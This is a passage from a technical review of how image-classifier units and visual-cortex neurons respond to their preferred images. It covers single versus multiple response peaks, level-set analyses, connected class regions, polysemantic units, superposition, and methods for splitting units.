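| Network that supplied the unit | Stretched layer | Standard classifiers | Robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Standard | Middle | 48% | 26% |
| Standard | Late | 78% | 64% |
| Robust | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
| Robust | Middle | 72% | 86% |
| Robust | Late | 72% | 89% |

People recognized the robust network's preferred images about as well as real photographs. A neuron can therefore have a clear preferred image and still respond strongly to other images that people find harder to recognize.

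The method also worked on hidden units, which are closer to those in the 2009 experiment. The researchers tested 50 units in each of two hidden layers and stretched the pixels. In the robust network, 88% of searches in the middle layer and 89% in the late layer reached the level of the best photograph, compared with 67% and 27% in the standard network.

### Whether the images form one set

Searching for images far from the reference produced more variety than repeating an ordinary search. When Tausani and colleagues kept only the squeeze goal, the images activated the units strongly but stayed about as far from the reference as the random starting images. When they used both goals and stretched the middle layer, the images' activations in that layer differed more from each other than those of random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

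They also estimated the dimension of the set of images for one chickadee-detecting unit in the robust network, using 500 images for each stretched layer. A linear method needed 230 to 340 components to account for 95% of the variation, while a method based on each image's two nearest neighbors gave a dimension of only 10 to 30. This suggests that the images lie on strongly curved surfaces. But distances to near neighbors don't show whether there is one surface or several, since separate surfaces could all have the same dimension.

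The distances and the dimension don't measure how far the response falls between two of the images. Measuring that requires searching for a path of images along which the response stays high, as Vrabel and colleagues did between two "jackfruit" photographs. Simply blending the two images would be a poor substitute, especially when they differ in viewpoint, because the halfway image would show two faint objects instead of one object turned halfway.

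## Separate peaks in trained image classifiers

A unit has several peaks if the images that strongly activate it form several separate sets. Wang and Ponce ran 792,000 searches on 360 units of a trained image classifier and concluded that the units generally have several peaks. Researchers have also found a path of gradually changing images between almost any two images that a network assigns to the same class, and the path never leaves that class. Both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different responses and different sets of images.

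### How a level set reveals another peak

Wang and Ponce use level sets, the contour lines of the response landscape. According to Morse theory, if no peak, pit or pass has a height between two levels, bending and stretching can turn one level set into the other without tearing or gluing. So if the two level sets have different numbers of pieces, there must be a peak, pit or pass at a height between them.

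The invented unit described earlier has response u² + 0.2u and peaks of 1.2 and 0.8. All images with a response of 1 have u = 0.90, and they form one connected set around the higher peak. A response of 0.5 occurs at both u = 0.61 and u = −0.81, so this level set has two pieces. These two level sets alone are enough to show that the number of pieces changes somewhere between 0.5 and 1, the range that contains the second peak at 0.8.

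A new piece of a level set can surround either a new peak or a pit within a large region of high responses, just as an island with a lake has a second shoreline around the lake. Telling the two cases apart also requires knowing which side of the new piece has the higher response.

### Maps of neurons and units

Nobody can trace a whole level set in thousands of dimensions, so Wang and Ponce first looked at two-dimensional slices. They used recordings from 90 sites in monkey visual cortex. For each site, a search with an image generator had already found an image that made the neurons fire strongly. They then measured responses to a grid of images whose generator inputs lay on a half-sphere that passed through this peak.

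On such a map, a level set consists of closed loops and lines that end at the map's edge. Wang and Ponce traced 21 levels on each map and recorded the lowest level at which the level set was still a single loop. This level tended to be lower in later visual areas than in earlier ones (its rank correlation with the area's place in the sequence was −0.565). Maps from the latest area more often showed one sharp, isolated hill, while maps from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more often showed several hills on high ground. Units in an image classifier showed a similar trend with depth, with a correlation of −0.589.

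Some loops also had a simple meaning. For one neuron in the latest area, the loop at 80% of the maximum response took a round, reddish object through nearly the whole hue circle. Many other loops corresponded to changes that are hard to describe.

These maps show only the area around one peak. Many more peaks may lie outside a map that shows a single hill, and a loop may open only because a broad hill reaches the map's edge. Wang and Ponce therefore searched for level sets in the generator's whole image space, which they could do only for the network.

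### Searches from a peak and from random starts

The generator turns 4,096 numbers, written z, into an image G(z). For each unit, Wang and Ponce first found a strongly activating image x*. They then looked for images with a chosen response c by minimizing

|f(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), x*)

where D is the perceived difference between two images. They measured it with LPIPS, which compares the activations that the images produce in another network, and they counted only the part of the image that affects the unit. A positive β keeps the search close to x*, and a negative one drives it away. They used five search conditions:

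- from the peak, staying as close to it as possible (β = 5)
- from the peak, getting as far from it as possible (β = −5)
- from a random start, getting as far from the peak as possible (β = −5)
- from the peak and from a random start, ignoring distance (β = 0, two baselines)

Wang and Ponce used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the method that made Tausani and colleagues' network robust. They chose it because it ranked high on a leaderboard that compares networks with brain recordings. For each of 60 units in each of six layers, they searched for 11 response levels under the five conditions and ran each search 40 times, for a total of 792,000 searches.

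If a level set is connected, a search that starts at the peak should get as far from it as one that starts at random. But in every layer, the searches that started at random reached more distant images. In two middle parts of the network, they got 1.53 and 1.62 times as far on average, and the ratio was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets are generally not connected. They describe the peaks of middle-layer units as better connected, by something like mountain ridges, and those of high-layer units as more isolated.

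Wang and Ponce also used the searches from the peak to measure the shape of each hill. They divided the distance from the peak to the farthest image at a given response level by the distance to the nearest image at that level. This ratio is 1 for a round hill and large for a long, narrow one. In the penultimate layer it averaged only 1.77, so the response fell at a similar rate in every direction. In middle layers it was much larger, so some changes to the image barely affected the unit's response while others quickly reduced it.

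They describe the response of a unit in a high layer as several smooth, nearly round hills, each around a separate peak. Close to a peak, the response depends mainly on how different an image looks from the image at the peak. Further away, this no longer holds, because other, very different-looking images also activate the unit.

How round a hill is depends on how one measures distance. Shifting a texture by a pixel can change most pixel values while hardly changing how it looks, so a hill that is round when distance means perceived difference may be elongated when distance means difference in pixel values. The Stretch-and-Squeeze experiments suggest that this happens, because output units of a similar robust network tolerated much larger pixel changes in some directions than in others.

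### Problems with comparing distances

The distance ratio mixes two things, the separation between peaks and the width of each one. Take the earlier response u², with its separate peaks at p and −p. A search that starts at p and keeps to a given level can't cross to the other side, while a random search can. With ordinary distance on a sphere of norm 1, the results are:

| Response level | Distance reached from the peak | Distance reached from random starts | Ratio |
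|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of maximum | 1.05 | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| 50% of maximum | 0.77 | 1.85 | 2.41 |
| 80% of maximum | 0.46 | 1.95 | 4.24 |

The peaks are equally separate in all three rows, and the ratio grows only because the level set around p gets smaller. A ratio of 1.6 in middle layers is therefore not good evidence that ridges join the peaks there, and larger ratios in high layers could partly reflect narrower peaks. The level at which two pieces join would be more informative because it gives the depth of the dip between them.

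Wang and Ponce's conclusion also rests on their stated assumption that a search within a connected level set can reach every part of it. A search designed to keep increasing its distance from the peak may get stuck. For example, a ridge might run 3 kilometers east from the peak, double back to a point 2 kilometers east and 1 kilometer north of the peak, and then run another 9 kilometers north. A walker who only moves away from the peak stops at the bend, 3 kilometers out. The far end of the ridge is 10.2 kilometers from the peak, so the ratio of the two distances is 3.4, even though the ridge is connected throughout.

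The formula adds some further uncertainty because it penalizes missing the desired response level but doesn't forbid it. With β = −5, a search improves its score by moving 0.5 away from that level if this increases the perceived difference by more than 0.1.

The generator matters more, because a path between two peaks may pass through images that the generator can't produce. In the earlier ring example with b = 0.9, the response along a path from p to −p through q never falls below 90% of the maximum. If the generator could only make images without any of pattern q, every remaining path would pass through a response of zero, and two peaks with a shallow dip between them would look completely separate. Limiting the images in this way can only make peaks look more separate than they are, because removing images can't create a new path.

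Even so, poor searches alone probably don't explain the results in high layers. When Xiao and Kreiman blended pairs of separately found images, the halfway blends also activated units in the deepest layers they tested less than the original images did. This evidence has similar limits, since it covers only one path between each pair and relies on generator images. Together, the results make it likely that many high-layer units have several peaks among generator images, but they don't show that these peaks remain separate in the full image space.

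### Paths between images of the same class

Work on the full image space has mostly studied the class a network chooses. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between images to which CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, gave the same label. They first tried a straight blend. If it left the class, they changed the midpoint by as little as they could to bring it back, and then repeated the procedure on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

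- two photographs with the same label
- a photograph and a picture of something else that they had altered until it received the same label
- a photograph and random noise that they had altered in the same way

They found a path every time, so each class seems to form one connected region that includes photographs, misleading pictures and noise. The region isn't convex, though. A random blend of two photographs from a class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, but a blend of five or more usually left it.

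This test concerns the network's final label, not the activation of a unit, and it doesn't require the images on the path to look natural. It also allows weak responses, because with 1,000 classes the most probable class can have a probability only slightly above 0.1%.

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether these regions have holes. They joined four images of a class in a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface of images from the same class, like a soap film on a wire. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, including modern ones. In a test region with a known hole, the method correctly failed, unless the hole was smaller than the method's resolution of half a gray level per pixel.

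A unit whose top images form a ring would behave differently at high responses. For the response u² + v², the images above half the maximum form a thick ring, and no surface within the ring can fill a loop that goes all the way around it. Swaminathan and Akgün's result doesn't rule out such rings, because they again checked only the final label, and a ring of very strong responses can lie within a class region that has no hole. Their surfaces could also pass through images that look unnatural or have pixel values outside the normal range.

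Vrabel and colleagues used a stricter measure, the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the chosen class. They required the loss to stay below 0.001 along the path, which means a probability of at least 99.9%. For straight blends between 5,000 pairs of photographs, the median of the highest loss on the path was 1.79, or a probability of about 17%. In the examples they studied closely, including the two "jackfruit" photographs, a detour through an adjusted blend removed the dip. For the jackfruit pair, the largest change to any pixel was only 1–5% of the highest pixel value. If smaller dips remained, they repeated the procedure on each part of the path.

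One example from Vrabel and colleagues is especially similar to the 2009 experiment. They started from random noise and searched for images that an ImageNet classifier would label "golf ball" with high confidence. Different search settings produced one image that partly resembled a golf ball and another that looked like fine noise. After they adjusted a single intermediate image, the path between the two images had almost no loss. So two results of such a search can look like separate peaks and still belong to one connected set. But this is only one pair of images, and the loss was for an output class, not a hidden unit. The images along the path also didn't have to look natural, since one endpoint looked like noise.

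Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from one photograph and tried to turn it into a picture of something else without losing the network's confidence in the original class. Each step moved the image 1% of the way toward the target picture, but left out the part of the change that would affect the confidence. A small additional step then raised the confidence again. After 400 steps, an image of a goose looked like a Scottish terrier, but the network still confidently classified it as a goose.

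The researchers did this for about 1,000 photographs with five targets each. They then measured the average probability of the original class on straight paths from each photograph to its altered targets, and over triangles formed by the photograph and two altered targets:

| Network | Original photograph | Straight paths | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 96% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 88% | 93% | 83% |
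| DeiT-S (a vision transformer) | 85% | 94% | 68% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 76% | 73% | 59% |

In the ordinary ResNet-50, the probability is high along the straight paths but much lower over the triangles. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the region of high confidence to a star, with the photograph at the center and an arm toward each target. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, confidence is also high in much of the space between the arms. Wang and Ponce studied adversarially trained networks, so their results may not carry over to ordinary ones.

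These experiments measure an output probability. The altered targets look like natural photographs of the wrong object, but the images along the straight paths are blends. The method also can't find a separate peak, because it starts at the photograph and stays where confidence is high, so everything it reaches is connected to the start.

### Why both results can hold

A class probability can stay near 100% while the activation behind it falls dramatically. An ImageNet classifier gives each of its 1,000 classes a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. If one class has score s and the other 999 have a score of zero, its probability is

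eˢ / (eˢ + 999)

which passes 99.9% at a score of about 13.8. Suppose the score is 300 at two images and falls to 20 on the best path between them. The output unit then has two very prominent peaks, with a dip of 93%, yet the loss on this path never comes near 0.001. Scores of this size do occur. Linse and colleagues' searches reached averages of about 300 for output units of ResNet18. Connected regions of high class probability therefore don't show that even the output unit has a single peak.

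These results apply less directly to hidden units, since an output adds up the responses of many of them. Suppose one hidden unit has the response u², another has v², and the output unit adds the two. The first hidden unit has two separate peaks, at p and −p. Along a path from p through q to −p, its response falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1. The second unit's response rises and falls by the same amount, so the output stays at 1 throughout. In this network, Wang and Ponce would correctly find separate peaks in the hidden unit, and Vrabel and colleagues would correctly find a path along which the output never drops.

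The same unit can also give both results, depending on the choice of images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* that two images can be connected in the full image space but disconnected within a slice of it. The generator's images form such a slice, though a curved one. The path studies allowed any change to the pixels, including the faint patterns that restored the network's confidence in blended photographs. The generator may be unable to reproduce those patterns.

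Breaks between regions within a slice of image space are still informative. Li and colleagues counted the separate same-label regions along straight lines between training images. Networks with fewer regions had a smaller gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 within each of three architectures. Training with larger learning rates or smaller batches produced fewer regions. A count of separate regions among generator images could also be useful to someone who cares only about fairly natural images, even if paths through unnatural images connect all the regions.

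One could settle the matter for hidden units by applying Vrabel and colleagues' method to a unit's raw activation, using images from different random starts. Doing this with the generator and then with free pixels would show how much of the dip comes from the generator. The path experiments described here don't test hidden units this way.

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that connections result mainly from the large number of dimensions. Their argument is a conjecture for networks with random weights. They divide the image space into tiny cubes and mark those where the response lies in a given range. If each cube is marked independently with the same probability, the marked cubes form large connected clusters in two dimensions once that probability exceeds about 59%, but in d dimensions the threshold is only around 1/d. They also joined two synthetic images in an untrained network, using a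 path of four straight segments.

This argument is much weaker for the strongest responses than for typical ones, because so few images produce them. For 784 pixels, the threshold is around 0.1%, but even for a linear unit with no constant, fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ evenly spread images of fixed norm reach half the maximum response. These images are connected because they all surround the same peak, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain why. We also can't infer from it whether the strongest images for a deeper unit surround one peak or several.

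## Units that respond to several kinds of image

The output unit for "bell pepper" in an image classifier has to respond to red peppers and green ones, whole or sliced. These are facets of the unit, kinds of image that look different but that people call by the same name. A polysemantic unit responds to features that people see as unrelated, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers.

Both terms describe how people sort images, while a peak is a property of the unit's response. Red and green peppers lie on one ridge if the response stays high as the pepper's color gradually changes from red to green. They are separate peaks if every path between them passes through images with a clearly lower response. A polysemantic unit can also have either two peaks or only one.

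Whether a unit's images show facets of one feature or unrelated features also depends on which concepts people have in mind. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, but notes that a broader concept can sometimes cover several narrower ones. "Food" would cover both donuts and carrots. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) shows a unit whose top images include toy windmills and dogs. It seems to respond to triangular shapes, such as the windmills' blades and the dogs' ears.

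### One search for each kind of image

Random starts usually led to the same picture, so Nguyen and colleagues chose starts that already resembled different facets. They studied CaffeNet, which has eight layers. For an output unit, multifaceted feature visualization works as follows:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training images of the unit's class.
2. Record the 4,096 activations that each image produces in the last hidden layer.
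3. Reduce these 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images vary most.
4. Reduce the 50 numbers to 2 with t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a flat map.
5. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centers and adjusts the centers until they settle.
6. Average the 15 images closest to each center, pixel by pixel, to get a blurry starting image.
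7. Run activation maximization from each of the ten starting images, with jitter and a smoothing step.

The pictures for one unit can be very different from each other. Those for "movie theater" include rows of seats and the outside of the building, by day and by night. Those for "bell pepper" include single red peppers, groups of peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Averages of 15 images worked better than single images or averages of 50 or more.

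Hidden units don't correspond to a class that could supply images, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images that activated each unit most, the top 2% of the 50,000 validation images. For convolutional layers, they used patches the size of the unit's receptive field.

Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for a unit began to differ in rotation, pose and color, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. However, Nguyen and colleagues picked these examples by hand. Units in higher layers also receive input from a larger part of the image, so their pictures can vary more.

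The 2% limit is quite loose. The validation set contains only 50 images of each class, so under this limit at least 950 of an output unit's top 1,000 images belong to other classes. If activations followed a bell curve, the weakest of the 1,000 images would be only about half as far above the average as the strongest. A cluster can therefore consist of images that activate the unit only moderately, and it need not lie near a peak.

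### What the clusters show about peaks

Nguyen and colleagues also ran searches that started between two facets. They took two photographs of the same class from different clusters, made eight blends of the two and started a search from each blend. Most searches ended at one facet or the other, and few produced a mixture.

But some starting images led to a different facet from the one they showed. For "fishing reel", the two starting images closest to a photograph of a fisherman produced a close-up of a reel, and only the third closest produced a fisherman. For "bell pepper", starting images of cut-open or stuffed peppers seemed to produce whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common.

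The test gives some evidence of separate basins, but it doesn't show how deep the dip between them is. In the earlier ring example with b just below 1, searches also end at one of two opposite images, even though the response barely drops along a path between them. The smoothing step, like blurring, can also move the end points away from the peaks.

Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at ten in advance, so it isn't evidence of how many peaks a unit has. K-means with k set to 10 divides any set of images into ten clusters. A unit whose top images form a ring would yield ten different pictures from one connected set. A linear unit would also yield ten clusters of photographs, but all ten searches would end at the same image if they ran long enough. The number of clearly different pictures the searches produce is therefore more informative than the number of clusters. Nguyen and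 colleagues leave the true number of facets as an open problem.

In the two fully connected hidden layers, the searches often produced only one picture. One unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, human faces and trucks, but searches that started from averages of very different photographs all led to something like a turtle with goggles. For another unit, searches that started from photocopiers and trucks ended at a yellow dog. The 2009 finding of a single pattern reappeared in a much larger network, even with starting points chosen to produce variety.

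Nguyen and colleagues could not determine what these units detect. The turtle unit might combine several unrelated features, or it might respond to a curved, goggle-like outline that appears in most of the photographs that activate it most strongly. They tried two methods of highlighting the pixels responsible for the activation, but neither settled the question.

### Other ways to find facets

Nguyen and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues (2015) with the first method for showing several facets. The method blocks some of the paths the gradient takes back to the image, so the search follows only part of what excites the unit. It showed only two facets per output unit.

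*Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, rewards a batch of images for differing from one another, as Cadena and colleagues later did. This method needs no photographs or clusters, but the article warns that rewarding difference can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. The article also shows a unit that responds to both animal faces and car bodies.

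In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) chose the facets in advance. They studied CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One of its units may respond to photographs of a famous person, drawings of that person and the person's written name. They trained simple classifiers to recognize categories such as faces, text and buildings, then used them to steer the search toward one category at a time. This produces clearly separated pictures, but it can't reveal a facet outside those categories.

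All three methods change the search or its objective, so they can find images that a unit responds to but an ordinary search misses. However, these images may not be peaks of the unit's own response.

### When two features give two peaks

Whether a polysemantic unit has two peaks depends on how it combines its inputs. Let p and q be perpendicular patterns of norm 1, where p looks like a clock and q looks like a cauliflower. Let u and v be an image's components along p and q. The allowed images also have norm 1.

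First, suppose that the unit takes the larger of the two:

f(x) = max(u, v)

The response has two equally high peaks, one at the clock and one at the cauliflower, and dips to 0.71 between them, as with max pooling over two perpendicular patterns.

Now suppose that the unit adds the two:

f(x) = u + v

This is a linear unit with weights p + q, so it has exactly one peak. The best image contains both patterns in equal strength and gives a response of 1.41, while either pattern alone gives 1. Nearly every search ends at this mixture. If clocks and cauliflowers never appear together in photographs, the unit's top photographs will each show one or the other, and none will look like the image the search produces.

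Feature detectors often have a threshold below which they give no output. With a threshold t, the sum becomes

f(x) = ReLU(u − t) + ReLU(v − t)

and the number of peaks depends on t:

| Threshold t | Response to one pattern | Response to the equal mixture | Lowest response on the best path between them | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | the mixture |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.78 | clock, cauliflower and mixture |
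| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | clock, cauliflower and mixture |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | clock and cauliflower |

At t = 0.2 the mixture is the highest peak, but a search that starts from a faint clock ends at the clock, because the cauliflower detector is below its threshold and contributes nothing to the gradient. The clock peak has a prominence of only about 0.02, but an ordinary search cannot cross the dip. Starting a search from photographs can therefore reveal a facet that is barely a separate peak.

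The result also depends on the limit placed on the image, as it did for the two bright dots. If each pixel can vary freely between 0 and 1 and the patterns occupy different parts of the image, both can appear at full contrast. The adding unit still responds most strongly to an image with both patterns, but for the unit that takes the larger value, the two peaks join into one connected set.

The clock and cauliflower come from a real channel in ResNet-50, reported in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). The photographs that activate it most show digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the image produced by activation maximization contains parts of both. This resembles the adding unit, but the target was a whole channel, so units at different positions could also have responded to different patterns.

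### Superposition

Hesse and colleagues give two reasons why a channel can become polysemantic, both based on *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). First, a network may store each feature as a combination of units, even if it has enough units to give every feature its own. Second, a layer may store more features than it has units, which is called superposition, so the combinations overlap.

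For example, two units can store three features. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the features, and let the activations be

unit 1 = a + 0.71c

unit 2 = b + 0.71c

If only one feature is present at a time, it can be identified in the next layer from the activations of units 1 and 2. Feature a activates only unit 1, feature b only unit 2, and feature c both equally. But if a and b occur together, each with strength 1, they produce activations of 1 and 1, the same activations as feature c alone with strength 1.41. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together, as in Hesse and colleagues' example of a beak and a car mirror.

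Each unit in this example is polysemantic and adds its features. If a, b and c are the components of the image along perpendicular patterns, unit 1 has one peak, at a mixture of the first and third patterns, which is a combination that superposition relies on being rare. Superposition can therefore produce polysemantic units without adding any peaks, although thresholds in the lower layers could separate the features again.

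### How many units are polysemantic

Recent measurements usually start with the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Dreyer and colleagues took the top 100 for each unit in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit, computed a CLIP embedding of each crop and divided the embeddings into two clusters. A large distance between the clusters, compared with the distances within them, suggests that the unit responds to two features.

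Most of the 2,048 units seemed to respond to one feature, while a few hundred looked more polysemantic. These counts are rough because the score varies continuously and Dreyer and colleagues set no cutoff. One of the clearer polysemantic units responded to lipstick and boars, and another to printed letters and orcas. The count of polysemantic units can be too high, because CLIP separates dogs from windmills even if the windmill unit responds to the same shape in both.

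*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a similar score, one minus the similarity between the average descriptions of the two clusters. Its scores for clarity, similarity and polysemanticity had correlations above 0.74 with the judgments of more than 200 people. Polysemanticity was higher in a narrow network, ResNet18, than in wider ones, as expected if a shortage of units causes superposition. A penalty that kept more units inactive during training reduced polysemanticity.

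But the effect of width isn't settled. Dreyer and colleagues saw signs of less polysemanticity in ResNet-34, which has 512 units in the penultimate layer, than in ResNet-101, which has 2,048. They left a proper comparison for later work.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, report higher scores in the last block of ResNet-50 than in the block before it. Most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters. This is weak evidence for several reasons:

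- To find out how well random data would cluster, they rotated the image descriptions at random. But a rotation leaves all distances between the descriptions unchanged, so it can't remove any clusters.
- Their method considers only two to five clusters, so it never tests whether one is enough.
- The ranking of channels depended heavily on the settings. Rankings based on 40 and 50 top patches had a correlation of only about 0.42.

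They also replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. For ten high-scoring channels, a patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it significantly. This is surprising if the channels respond strongly to both clusters. One possible explanation is that the second cluster contains images that activate the channel less. Another is that the new patch doesn't fit the rest of the image.

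In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored the interpretability of over 70 million units in 835 vision models. Their program takes example images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then estimates which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the average probability the program assigns to the correct answer. Scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with human results.

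A low score does not show that a unit is polysemantic, because the unit might respond to one feature that is hard to see or that the program's similarity measure ignores. Studies also differ on whether better networks have clearer units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units, while *SemanticLens* found clearer units in a more extensively trained ResNet-50. The two studies used different measures and very different numbers of models, so neither result establishes a reliable trend in polysemanticity.

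Polysemantic units are also hard to label automatically. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents a method that describes each unit in a few words, and lists polysemantic units as a limitation. Giving a unit several labels only partly solves the problem.

### Splitting a unit

If different features reach a unit through different units in the layer below, one can separate them there. This is the idea behind PURE. For each of a unit's top 100 images, Dreyer and colleagues calculate the contribution of every lower unit i:

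Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂f/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit and ∂f/∂Aᵢ is the rate at which the upper unit's response f rises with it. They divide the resulting lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means and treat each cluster as a "virtual" unit. A new image belongs to the virtual unit whose cluster center is closest.

This separated the images better than clustering the activations of the unit's whole layer, which also depend on objects irrelevant to the unit. But a virtual unit only sorts images. It has no response function of its own, so one can't easily run activation maximization on it.

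Hesse and colleagues separate the features of a polysemantic channel by changing the network's connections. They replace the channel with two new ones, one for each feature, and remove the connections in each that mainly serve the other feature. A third channel corrects for the connections that both new channels share, so the network's output stays the same. Across the polysemantic channels they found, the first new channel produced 114% of the original activation for its own class and −9% for the other. The second produced 125% and −21%.

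For the clock and cauliflower channel, activation maximization on the new channels produced pictures that showed the two features more separately, although the clock picture still contained faint cauliflower patterns. The method needs class labels and handles two features at a time.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove both restrictions. Their clustering method chooses the number of clusters from the data and can leave unclear images out. It then divides the unit's weights among new subunits. Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 for lower units that respond to fur, strings and curved edges. If fur dominates one cluster, strings dominate the other and edges matter equally to both, the subunits receive these weights:

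| | Fur | Strings | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| First subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

When DUNE splits a unit, the subunits' activations always add up to the original unit's activation before its nonlinear function. In this sense, every unit that DUNE splits is an adding unit. How the lower layers respond to images that contain both features determines whether the unit has one peak, at a mixture of the features, or several. The evidence that a unit is polysemantic comes from how clearly the clusters separate, not from the split itself, since any list of weights can be divided in many ways.

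Sparse autoencoders take a different approach, in which a feature doesn't have to belong to one unit. The disadvantage is that they reproduce the original activations only approximately. Bağcı and colleagues compared several of them with DUNE on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned without labels. Each method produced up to eight times as many features as the layer has units:

| Method | Similarity of top images | Classification accuracy | Variation in activations reproduced |
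|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36 | 84.3% | 100% |
| TopK autoencoder | 48 | 82.2% | 89% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 52 | 81.3% | 85% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 57 | 82.9% | 90% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 23 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| DUNE | 65 | 84.3% | 100% |

The similarity score is 100 when DINOv2 represents all of a feature's top images identically. By this measure, DUNE's subunits are much more consistent than the original units. However, when three AI models judged pairs of image sets, an older method called Semi-NMF won 78% of its comparisons, against 67% for DUNE and 43% for the original units. Semi-NMF reproduced only 57% of the variation in the activations.

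A feature that an autoencoder finds can still have several facets. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore generates a set of images for each feature instead of just the best one. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for 100 random autoencoder features, without knowing which method had produced them. All six gave this method higher average scores than MACO, which uses activation maximization. But they rated how clearly the images shared a meaning, so the higher scores don't show that the method found more of a feature's facets.

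### When units keep one feature

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied how units specialize during training. They used artificial data instead of images so that they knew every feature in advance. Each input was a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 well-separated clusters. For each cluster, the correct output depended on the number at a different position in the list. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to predict the outputs without giving it the cluster labels.

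They called a unit specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely toward one cluster's center and the number that mattered in that cluster. They then measured how much of the unit's squared activation came from this cluster:

| Activation function | Active units | Specialized | Specialized units with over half their squared activation from one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
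| GELU (a smooth ReLU) | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 58% | 72% |

About 10% of active ReLU units and about 42% of active ReGLU units were both specialized and mainly active for one cluster. Far more ReLU units were active, however, so these shares amount to about 400 ReLU units and about 170 ReGLU units. With random weight directions, almost no units counted as specialized.

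A unit with specialized weights can still respond to many clusters. The number that affects the correct output in one cluster also varies in all the others, where it has no effect. A ReLU unit with a large weight on this number will therefore often fire for inputs from the wrong cluster. A gated unit passes one weighted sum through a ReLU or a similar function, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. It can use one sum to detect the cluster and stay inactive for inputs from other clusters, which probably explains why ReGLU units did so well.

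These conditions favor units that each represent one feature. The clusters are well separated, and the network has 4,096 units for 25 cluster centers and 25 relevant numbers, so it can represent them without superposition. The experiment therefore can't show how common specialization is in a vision network with many more features than units.

In this network, the number of features a unit responds to is unrelated to its number of peaks. Each ReLU unit acts on a weighted sum of the inputs, so it has one peak when the input norm is fixed, whether it fires for a single cluster or for all 25.

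## Peaks in visual cortex and in networks fitted to it

Neuroscientists also ask whether a real neuron fires most for one image or for several. A neuron's response is its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it produces per second. Researchers can't calculate the gradient of a living neuron's firing rate, so they can't use ordinary activation maximization. Instead, they either evolve images while recording from the neuron, or train a network to predict its responses and search for images that maximize the predicted response.

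Most of the experiments below used recordings from macaque monkeys, in a sequence of visual areas that runs from V1 through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

### Evolving images from a neuron's firing

*Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) evolved an image for each recording site, then measured how the site's response changed with variations of that image. *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (Wang, 2023) gives the details. A monkey looked at a dot while images from a generator appeared for 100 milliseconds each. The search algorithm scored each image by the firing rate shortly after it appeared, then proposed 40 new images. The response increased significantly in 79% of 91 experiments and usually stopped rising after about 30 minutes.

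Wang and Ponce then recorded responses to 101 images on a half-sphere around the evolved one, the kind of map they also used for their level-set analysis. Responses mostly fell smoothly in all directions. To describe this, they fitted a bell-shaped function to each map. For a perfectly round hill, it is

f = b + A exp(κ cos θ)

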